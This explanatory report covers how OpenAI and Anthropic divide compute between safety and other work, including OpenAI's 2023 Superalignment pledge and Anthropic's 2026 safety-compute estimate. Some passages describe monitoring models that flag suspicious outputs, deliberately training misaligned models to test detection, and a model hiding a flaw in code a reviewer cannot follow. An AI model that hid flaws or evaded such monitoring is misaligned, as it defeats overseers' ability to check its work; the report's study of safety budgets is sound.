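# How AI developers divide staff and compute between safety work and everything else

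## What is divided, and what counts as safety work

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are among the few companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies are short of both skilled people and compute, the processing capacity of AI chips over time. Compute costs them more than staff. Chips and the infrastructure around them cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same period in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). These expenses cover cloud services, data centre space, leased equipment and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

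Safety work, meaning work that makes models less likely to cause harm, draws on the same people and chips as a developer's other work. An engineer who spends a week testing a model for dangerous abilities does not spend that week on a product, and the chips running the tests are not available to serve customers. Outsiders find it hard to say how much of either goes to safety because developers publish little, and because people use the word "safety" for different activities and calculate its share from different totals.

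### One chip, several jobs

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. A customer's question is first turned into numbers, then chips repeatedly multiply these by the weights and add the results to produce an answer piece by piece. Engineers call this inference. Training starts with the same calculation, run on examples. The chips then measure how far the model's output is from the target and change each weight slightly to reduce the error.

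A safety experiment uses the same two operations, training and inference. To test whether a detection method can find a hidden flaw in a model, a researcher might train a copy of the model to have the flaw, then run the copy thousands of times while applying the method. The developer could have used the chips during those hours to serve customers or build a stronger model.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the division as an identity:

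x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute used for capability research (work meant to make models more capable), s is the share used for safety research, and i is the share used to serve customers. Every unit of compute goes to exactly one use, so s can rise only if x or i falls.

Anthropic describes its own compute similarly. On October 26, 2026, it published its Form S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US market regulator before selling shares. In a passage that Gan quotes, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one unit is as good as another, and says it uses this pool for research, model development, customers and internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes a similar phrase from the filing, "a single, shared resource across all workloads". But Anthropic's chips come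 from four designers: Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The company built a coordination layer that spreads jobs across all of them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays a report in Fortune.

A developer's compute is not a fully uniform pool. Anthropic warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to the new ones, and Gan gives the example of compute that was built for training after the training ends. But over a few months, while most chips are in use, treating compute as one pool seems a fair approximation.

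When a company's chips are all in use, giving more compute to safety research can also mean giving up sales. Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it has. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, it took in $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent serving them. At that average, moving $100 million of compute from customers to safety research would reduce sales by nearly $700 million. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic turned away its least valuable business first, and there might be no immediate loss if the compute came from capability research instead.

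### How OpenAI and Anthropic split their compute

The best public estimates for OpenAI come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips, spending and staff at AI companies. OpenAI has filed for a stock-market listing only confidentially, so there are no public accounts to check these estimates against. There are now two kinds of figure for Anthropic: an Epoch AI estimate that predates Anthropic's own filing, and bounds calculated from that filing.

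| Developer and period | Share of compute spending | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | Research and development, as Epoch AI estimated it; cited by Gan |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | The same; cited by Gan |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | Research and development, as Epoch AI estimated it from projections in the press |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at most 38% | Paying customers, from the filing; Gan |
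| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | Paying customers, from the filing; Gan and Tom's Hardware |

"Research and development" includes the long training runs that produce a new model and the many smaller experiments that come before them. Epoch AI titled its analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending "Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments". The category also includes some safety research, as Gan points out, so the share that goes to capability research alone must be lower than the share in the table, but we can't tell from these figures how much lower.

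The figures for paying customers' share of compute are upper limits. Tom's Hardware treats Anthropic's reported cost of revenue as the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Dividing that cost by total compute spending gives 27 percent for the first half of 2026, but the true share is lower if the cost of revenue includes anything other than compute. The remaining 73 percent covers free use of Claude and use by Anthropic's own staff, as well as training and research. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of the total, for training, research and internal use together.

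Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic has held up reasonably well. It rests on company projections of December 2025, which Epoch AI calls "optimistic" and which the news site The Information reported. The filing implies that at least 62 percent of that year's compute spending went to everything except paying customers, which is consistent with a research share of about 60 percent after allowing for free users.

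The share of compute going to research seems to have moved in opposite directions at the two companies. At OpenAI it fell from three quarters in 2024 to half in 2025. The amount of compute OpenAI used for research almost certainly still grew, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that its data centre capacity tripled in 2025, and half of the tripled total is twice as much as three quarters of the original. At Anthropic, the upper limit on the share used to serve customers fell from 44 percent in the first half of 2025 to 27 percent a year later. Spending on customers still more than doubled, while total spending nearly quadrupled.

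Newer totals are not broken down by use. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for all of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (2026). Tom's Hardware observes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. In the filing, as quoted by Gan, Anthropic says it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

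### Four kinds of safety work

Gan treats safety as one share, which suits a model of three competing uses. That is too coarse for tracking actual budgets, because safety activities use different resources and probably appear in different lines of the accounts. A more useful breakdown separates safety research, evaluation, monitoring and outsourced work. No developer publishes costs this way, so the claims below about chips and people are judgements based on the nature of the work.

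Safety research looks for methods that make models less likely to cause harm. Alignment research, for example, tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intended, and interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside them represent. Most safety research is experimental, and experiments on large models need many chips, but some of it is thinking, which needs very few. The balance between the two is an open question. Gan assumes in the baseline that half of the reference rate of safety learning would continue without dedicated compute, but nobody has measured this share.

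Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release. People matter more here, because someone who knows biology has to write the questions that would expose dangerous biological knowledge, and someone has to judge whether a strange answer reveals a real problem or a badly built test. Running the finished test takes chips, though usually far fewer than training the model did. Spending is shifting from payroll to chips as models take over more of the testing. According to Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic reports that Claude increasingly automates evaluations and safety audits.

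Monitoring is checking what models do while they run, whether for customers or inside the company. Typically, a smaller model reads the larger model's inputs and outputs and flags suspicious ones for a person to review. The amount to read grows in proportion to traffic, so monitoring needs mostly compute, plus a small staff to handle the flags. An accountant could reasonably book the monitoring of customer traffic as a cost of serving customers, and it would then be missing from figures for research compute.

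Outsourced work differs from the other three kinds in who does it. Contractors, testing firms, non-profit evaluators and government institutes may all do research, evaluation or monitoring. They mostly supply people, who do not appear in the developer's headcount. The developer supplies access to its model, some compute to run it on, and sometimes a fee. To avoid double counting, this report uses the names of the other three kinds only for work by a developer's own staff.

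Deciding what counts as safety work causes more difficulty than dividing it into types. Research that teaches a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and a better product. The extent to which safety work also makes models more capable is called spillover. A cloud provider can see from the outside whether a job is training or inference, but Gan notes that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Two people labeling the same week of jobs in good faith could reach quite different totals.

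Internal use of models also makes safety work harder to separate from other work. Anthropic's staff use Claude to run experiments, process training data, write code and carry out safety audits, and the company's accounts record all of this as internal use. Rai reports that this use, valued at the prices customers pay, exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses in April 2026, excluding pay in shares. But Anthropic's revenue was almost seven times its cost of serving in the first half of the year, so the compute behind the internal use probably cost much less than its value at customers' prices. A developer that valued its safety audits at customers' prices rather than at cost would report a much larger safety budget for the same audits.

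### Strategic work or overhead

Two developers could spend the same amount on safety for different reasons. One might expect to use the results to decide what to build next, while the other might need a report for a regulator or a large customer. This reference calls safety work strategic if it has a protected budget, first-rate resources and the power to change a decision. It calls safety work overhead if the company treats it as a cost of shipping a product and keeps it as small as the requirements allow. No accepted standard exists for telling the two apart, so this reference uses three working tests of its own.

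**Is the budget fixed in advance or left over?** Anthropic's chips are scarce enough that any safety experiment competes for them with paying customers and the next model. A safety team that gets only what remains after those two will lose compute when the company is busiest, which is likely to be around a major release. A budget fixed in advance protects against this, provided the developer says what it is a share of. Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI. This legal duty does not set an amount of compute for safety work.

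**Does the work get the strongest models and senior staff?** A safety team that has only last year's model may miss behaviour that appears only in this year's. Developers now also use their best models as research assistants, and Anthropic tells investors that the compute it devotes to internal use keeps accelerating its development. If capability researchers have generous access to the newest model and safety researchers do not, the safety side falls behind even if its headcount and nominal share stay the same. Senior staff matter because they choose which problems to work on and other senior people listen to them.

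**Can the results change a training or release decision?** This is the most demanding of the three criteria, and the easiest to claim. Anthropic gave investors some examples in its IPO filing. It delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). By Gan's account of the filing, it has also held back releases and limited early access so that safety measures could keep up. These are the company's own statements, though a prospectus is an odd place to exaggerate such things. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. If he is right, an admission of delay deserves more weight there than it would in a press release. The examples leave the cause unclear, because "security concerns" could mean a safety team's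 finding or a worry about theft. Only the former would show that safety research can stop a training run.

These tests can give conflicting results. A monitoring system may have no protected budget and run on a cheap model, yet have the power to shut down an agent within seconds. Overhead can also be valuable. A dull check that a regulator requires may prevent more harm than an ambitious research programme that finds nothing. The tests help show whether safety work is likely to survive when it becomes expensive, not how much good it does.

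### The same effort, different shares

Even after a developer settles which activities count as safety work, its safety share depends on the total used as the denominator. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on compute in a year, with $4 billion used to serve customers and $6 billion used for research and development, including $300 million for safety experiments. It has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are researchers, and 150 of those researchers work on safety.

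| Divided by | Size of the total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $6 billion | 5% |
| All compute the developer pays for | $10 billion | 3% |
| The same, plus compute on which cloud companies run its models | $12.5 billion | 2.4% |
| All operating expenses | $17 billion | 1.8% |
| Research staff | 1,000 people | 15% |
| All staff | 5,000 people | 3% |

Nothing about the safety effort changes from one row to the next, yet the highest share is more than eight times the lowest.

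Suppose the developer also spends $200 million on monitoring customer traffic and books it as a cost of serving. Safety research and monitoring together then take 5 percent of all compute. Dividing the same $500 million by research compute alone gives 8.3 percent, but research compute doesn't include the monitoring. If total compute quadruples the following year while safety research doubles to $600 million, the company can truthfully say that it doubled its safety research, even though that research's share of all compute fell from 3 percent to 1.5 percent.

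Real totals also depend on what is counted. Compute made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion of operating expenses in 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026), so a share of compute shrinks by roughly two fifths when restated as a share of all operating expenses. The hosting row also has a real counterpart, since Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's models on their own chips for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks that counting Microsoft's part might add around 25 percent to OpenAI's compute, with 50 percent as an upper bound. Whether to count it as OpenAI's is debatable, since OpenAI takes some of the revenue but does not control the chips.

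Measures of spending and computing capacity can also differ. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI estimate that Anthropic ended 2025 with about 70 percent of OpenAI's data centre capacity, measured in electrical power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for that year was only a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's. Timing may be one reason, because the bill covers the whole year and the capacity figure covers only the end of it. If a developer adds most of its chips in December, the compute it used for safety work that year will be a much smaller share of its year-end capacity than of its average capacity over the year.

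The compute used for AI development is even harder to estimate at Google and Meta, because their chips also run advertising and recommendation systems, and Google rents many of its own to outside customers. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of compute). A safety effort using 50,000 H100-equivalents would be 5 percent of the low figure and 2 percent of the high one.

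## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that research on keeping very powerful AI under control would get a fifth of the compute the company had at the time. Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team at the centre of that research, and people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it was still keeping the promise. Both accounts could be true, because the promise could be read to mean very different amounts of compute.

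### The promise and the plan

OpenAI announced the pledge together with a new team called Superalignment. The team had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of the pledge. In the first, the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the second, it dedicates the same 20 percent "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Much of the later argument is about the period and purpose added in the second version.

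Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. At the time, developers mostly aligned their models by asking people to compare a model's answers and training the model towards the ones they preferred. Leike expected this to stop working once people could no longer judge what models did. For example, a reviewer who can't follow a large program can't tell whether the model that wrote it has hidden a flaw in it.

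OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast amount of compute. To train it, the team wanted other models to help people check its work, since confirming a bug that an assistant has pointed out is easier than finding bugs unaided. The team would then automatically search the trained system for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. It also planned to train some misaligned models deliberately, to test whether its methods detected them.

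This plan depended more on chips than on staff. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said the aim was to "turn compute into alignment". The team had about 20 people, and he thought it was unlikely to grow beyond 100 in the four years, because copies of the automated researcher would do most of the work. He said 20 percent was large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, while a much larger share would have made people doubt that the company could still train leading models.

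### What 20 percent could mean

The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had "secured to date." Leike told Filan that this meant everything OpenAI had access to in July 2023 plus everything it had on order. Asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it grew, he said that it depended on how things went, and that the team might need much less, or might need more and have to ask for it.

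Many people missed the limit. The South China Morning Post described the project in a headline as using a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told listeners the project was taking "over 20% of their computational resources".

Even with the stock fixed, "compute" can mean a number of chips or an amount of work done on them. A fifth of the chips, running for four years, does four times as much work as a fifth of one year's chip time spread over those four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a report for Fortune magazine, Kahn (2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the amount. It could have been 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

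The table below shows each version as a share of all the compute OpenAI would be running, assuming its total triples every year. The late version provides 1 percent of the 2023 stock in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 percent in the fourth.

| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total compute (2023 stock = 1) | 20% each year | 5% each year | Mostly in year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
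| One | 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Two | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Three | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Four | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 40 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The most generous version of the pledge comes to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute over the four years, and the other two versions come to half a percent.

OpenAI's compute did roughly triple each year. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts it at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If the 2023 stock was 0.2 gigawatts, a fifth of it was 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of what OpenAI had two years later. The 0.2 gigawatts is a year-end figure, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so OpenAI was probably running less in July. But compute on order counts too, and if OpenAI had as much on order as in use, the later shares in the table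 would double. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity. Allowing for this, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows around fourfold a year. At that rate, even if OpenAI used a fifth of its 2023 stock for the pledge every year, that would be only 0.3 percent of the total by the fourth year.

One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than its investment in alignment. Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with earlier spending on alignment rather than with the total, and that it was "a lot more" than a threefold increase. He has a point, since an experiment that needs 1,000 chips for a week needs the same number however many the company owns. But experiments on the newest models need more compute as the models grow, so a fixed amount allows fewer of them each year.

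### What the team received

Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week that OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024). Leike ran the team and knew its budget, so his first-hand account establishes that there was a shortage, but he gave no figure for its size.

A few days later, Kahn reported that OpenAI never allocated the 20 percent, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. They said the team got far less through the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but managers routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.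 McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five of them said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after a staff revolt. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, OpenAI never set the compute aside, even while its chief scientist was co-leading the project.

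The anonymous sources may have exaggerated, since they were close to one side of a fight over resources. But they had a reason to hide their names, because OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never used this power and that he had not known of the clause. The sources' account fits Leike's, and OpenAI has not published a competing figure.

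No figure appeared until April 2026, when the New Yorker reported that the team had received around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. According to Tech Brew, the magazine's investigation drew on memos that Sutskever had compiled and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Amodei left OpenAI before the team existed, so his notes can't be the source of the figure. Tech Brew repeats the figure without attributing it to a particular document or person or making clear what it is a percentage of.

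If the 1 to 2 percent figure is a share of the 2023 stock, it falls below even the 5 percent version of the pledge. It could also be a share of all the compute OpenAI was running by May 2024, which would have been about 2.5 times the 2023 stock at the tripling rate. In that case, it would equal 2.5 to 5 percent of the 2023 stock. Only the late version of the pledge clearly allows for so little in the first year.

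There was a case for starting low, because a new team with nothing large to run would use little compute at first, however much it had been promised. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was really ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the schedule left roughly two years for the research problems before the work became mostly engineering. But the team was asking for more chips than it got, even though Leike had been confident in 2023 that OpenAI would provide compute beyond the 20 percent to a team with a good plan for using it. The refused requests therefore seem to me stronger evidence against OpenAI than the low percentage.

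### OpenAI's reply

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's resignation by thanking him and promising "to keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". According to Kahn, they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. On May 21, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update covering both today's models and "the far more capable systems we expect in the future". The company said such work "has always happened across OpenAI".

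Two months later, five senators sent OpenAI a letter (US Senate, 2024). Their first question was whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was. Their wording left out "secured to date" and any mention of superintelligence, so it described a larger amount of compute and a broader purpose than the original pledge.

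Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a letter that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent of compute for safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He still limited the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. He also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not only for one team. He gave no figure for the compute used so far.

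The announcement supports Kwon on the question of the team. In it, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and added that "we expect many teams to contribute". In 2023, well before the dispute, Leike also told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that a different team that was good at scaling up methods might end up using a lot of it. Kahn and Tech Brew both describe the compute as promised to the team, which goes further than the announcement did. The team's small budget therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. But OpenAI could only have kept it if other teams used a great deal of compute on superintelligence alignment, and I know of no public evidence that they did.

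The letter's broader purpose, AI safety in general, is harder to reconcile with the announcement, because the sentence containing the 20 percent mentions only superintelligence alignment. OpenAI also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. The purpose OpenAI gave for the compute is narrower than the letter's, even though the passage about existing efforts concerns the team's tasks rather than compute, and methods developed for current models may help with later ones.

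A broad definition could also have let OpenAI count compute it was already using. Leike told Filan that the work his old team called practical alignment, which included making ChatGPT a better product, had come to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, across many other teams. If their compute counted as safety research, OpenAI might have been meeting part of the pledge before making it. But Leike's claim of a more than threefold increase makes sense only if the 20 percent was mostly new compute.

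Kwon's letter also replaced "four years" with a multi-year period. The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still keep the late version of its pledge. That would take less than 1 percent of its compute in the final year if the tripling continues.

### The team's research and its end

The team published some research before it closed. In December 2023 it released a paper on experiments in which, according to Kahn, a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stands in for human supervisors, and the stronger one for a future system more capable than they are.

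Leike had described an early form of this research to Filan that summer. A group led by Collin Burns split existing problem sets into easy problems, which a small model could get right, and hard ones. The researchers then looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set. They hoped that a model supervised only on easy problems would handle the hard ones as its developers intended, so that people would not need to check answers they couldn't understand. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

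After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Fortune (2024) reported that they joined broader research efforts. Less than ten days later, the company announced a Safety and Security Committee with 90 days to prepare recommendations for the board. The committee would advise the board rather than run experiments, so it did not replace the team. The researchers may well have continued similar work elsewhere in the company, but no team was now responsible for the four-year goal. Leike had told Filan that if Superalignment missed it, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". OpenAI has since dissolved its AGI readiness and preparedness teams too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

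OpenAI presented Superalignment as strategic work but treated it more like overhead. In practice the team had no protected budget, because it went through the same quarterly process as other research and could not get extra compute when it asked. At first it did have senior staff and access to strong models. Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, helped lead it, and Leike told Filan that the team had tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on alignment research tasks and found it not smart enough to be very useful. By the end of 2023 Sutskever was no longer directing the work, and according to the New Yorker, the team's experiments ran on the oldest chips.

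The announcement also did not give the team any power over training or releases. Leike hoped that the team's methods would help to align GPT-5 and make it clearer whether a model was safe to release. He worried that experts might have doubts about a model but be unable to prove them, while every week of delay cost a lot in lost sales. He wanted to get better at measuring alignment so that there would be less to argue about. Better measurements might have persuaded OpenAI's leaders to delay a release, but the team could not have required it.

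### What would make such a pledge checkable

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has kept the pledge. A checkable pledge needs a stated total amount of compute, a period, a definition of the work that counts and someone to verify it.

OpenAI pledged a percentage of its compute but has never published the total it applied to. Stating the pledge in chip-hours would have avoided much of the confusion. If the total was 50,000 chips, for example, using a fifth of them for four years would come to about 350 million chip-hours, while using 5 percent each year over the same period would come to about 88 million. Either figure would have shown which version OpenAI meant. The pledge would also have to specify a type of chip, because older chips do less work per hour than newer ones.

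A compute pledge needs a minimum for each quarter or year as well as an end date, since a developer that can postpone everything to the final year may close the team before then. A strict minimum could lead the team to waste compute, which Leike told Filan he wanted to avoid. Letting the team carry unused hours forward would mostly solve this problem.

A compute pledge needs to define which jobs count and state how much compute the developer already uses for them. If a developer already uses 8 percent of its compute for that work, a pledge of 20 percent adds only 12 percentage points. In OpenAI's case, the most useful detail would have been whether improving ChatGPT's behaviour counted.

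The verifier should come from outside the company. Leike argued to Filan that an audit of a company's AI systems "truly needs to be independent of the lab", and that his own team was poorly suited to do one because it was part of OpenAI. He was talking about model safety, but the same conflict of interest arises when a company reports on its own use of compute. An auditor could read the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, then ask researchers what a sample of the jobs was for. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor could report whether the developer had met its minimum without revealing to competitors how many chips the developer has.

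## Anthropic's 2026 estimate of its safety compute

In an estimate published on September 17, 2026, Anthropic said that safety work had taken about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20. The safety share was about 12 percent within the research driven by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks largely on their own. OpenAI has never given a figure of this kind for its pledge.

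Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that also covers how much of the company's research Claude does and how the company oversees its agents. Five days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI developers to slow down together. Anthropic wrote that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated, so the 6 percent describes current practice and is not a target.

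### How Anthropic counted

The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, describes the measurement as a snapshot of how Anthropic used all its computing resources that week. Press accounts imply that Anthropic first separated the compute for AI research and development from everything else, such as answering customers' questions, and then sorted the research compute into safety and capability work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work. The 6 percent is apparently the safety compute divided by all the research compute.

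Some research makes a model both safer and more capable. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced both goals equally, and for this reason calls its figures conservative. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute, of which 6 go mainly to safety, 10 serve both purposes equally and 84 go mainly to capabilities. Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share would be 6 percent. Splitting the mixed compute evenly would make it 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would make it 16 percent.

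How conservative the 6 percent figure is therefore depends on how much mixed work there was. The rule also covers only evenly balanced projects, so if Anthropic counted a project that was 60 percent safety and 40 percent capability entirely as safety, that raised the figure. Still, the rule errs toward understating safety compute, as it should when a company reports on itself, and it is stricter than the broad definition in OpenAI's letter to the senators.

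Monitoring of customer traffic is probably excluded from both the 6 percent and the total used to calculate it. Anthropic also monitors its own research agents, but that monitoring is harder to classify because it could reasonably count as either safety work or part of running the research.

Anthropic cautions that the share of compute spent on safety does not directly show the overall effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This is fair, since a researcher studying the inside of a finished model may need a few chips for an afternoon, while training that model may have occupied thousands of them for weeks. But a developer could use the same argument to excuse almost any low share, and the argument is weakest for the experiments that safety teams most often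 lack chips for, such as training many altered copies of a large model to see which ones misbehave.

### What the 12 percent refers to

At least one outlet, EconoTimes, reported that AI-driven work used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute, in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is very likely a mistake, because four other accounts treat 12 percent as a safety share. Infobae, Globes and The Indian Express had all reported in September that about 12 percent of the compute used by AI-driven research went to safety. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research, which is less precise about both the work and the total.

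Read correctly, the two percentages put a limit on how much of the research compute agents were driving. Let a be the AI-driven fraction of research compute and r the safety share of the remainder. Then

0.06 = 0.12a + r(1 − a)

Since r cannot be negative, a can be at most one half. If AI-driven research used a quarter of the compute, for example, r would be 4 percent. Out of every 100 units of research compute, AI-driven research would use 25, including 3 for safety, and 3 of the other 75 units would also go to safety.

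In that example, agents drive half of the safety compute but only 22 of the 94 units of capability compute, or 23 percent. Whatever value a takes, the agent-driven share of safety compute in July was a little over twice that of capability compute. One explanation is that Anthropic's safety researchers hand more of their experiments to Claude. Another is that the huge training runs, which are nearly all capability work, count as human-driven and add to the capability total. The second would fit the company's remark about frontier training, and both may be true.

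The 12 percent is also separate from the better-known claim that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development. According to IT之家, Anthropic based that index on a sample of about 15,000 development tasks from its July records. Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated they were. The index measures who does the work, and a task that Claude leads may use very little compute or a lot.

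### As a share of all compute

Anthropic's percentage excludes the chips used to serve customers. Multiplying it by the fraction of compute that goes to research would give safety's share of the company's total compute, but only estimates of that fraction are available.

| Assumed research share | Basis of the assumption | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 | 3.6% |
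| 66% | Training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, on Tom's Hardware's figures | 4.0% |
| 73% | Everything except paying customers in the same half-year | 4.4% |

These results are illustrations. Anthropic's safety share could lie outside the range of 3.6 to 4.4 percent, because the true research share could fall outside the range in the table. The 60 percent is an estimate for a different year. The 73 percent still includes free and office use, and the cost figure behind it may include more than compute, so it could be too high or too low. All three research shares are shares of money over many months, while the 6 percent measures compute use in one week.

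If Anthropic rounded the 6 percent to the nearest whole number, rounding alone widens the range of results to between 3.3 and 4.7 percent. In the invented example with 10 units of mixed work, counting half of that work as safety would give 6.6 to 8 percent. Including the monitoring of customer traffic would raise the share further.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $770 million a week. A safety share of 3.6 to 4.4 percent would be about $28 million to $34 million for the week, though the company probably spent less in July than later in the quarter.

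On the most generous reading, OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have amounted to about 2 percent of its compute over four years, roughly half of what Anthropic's July week implies, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The pledge covered only the alignment of superintelligence, while Anthropic's figure includes evaluations and work on present models. The totals also differ. Anthropic pays for the compute when a cloud company such as Amazon offers Claude to its own customers, Epoch AI notes, whereas OpenAI before 2026 did not pay for the equivalent, so the same safety effort would be a smaller fraction of Anthropic's total than of OpenAI's. If Anthropic held its percentage steady, its safety compute would grow as fast as its research compute, which is an advantage over pledging a fixed amount.

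### The pace of capability work

How much a given amount of safety research achieves depends on how fast the models change. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, judged in an assessment published on November 5, 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Mowshowitz quotes METR's report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of its training methods, training compute by area, headcount, code output and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information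 it considered too sensitive.

The central calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one.

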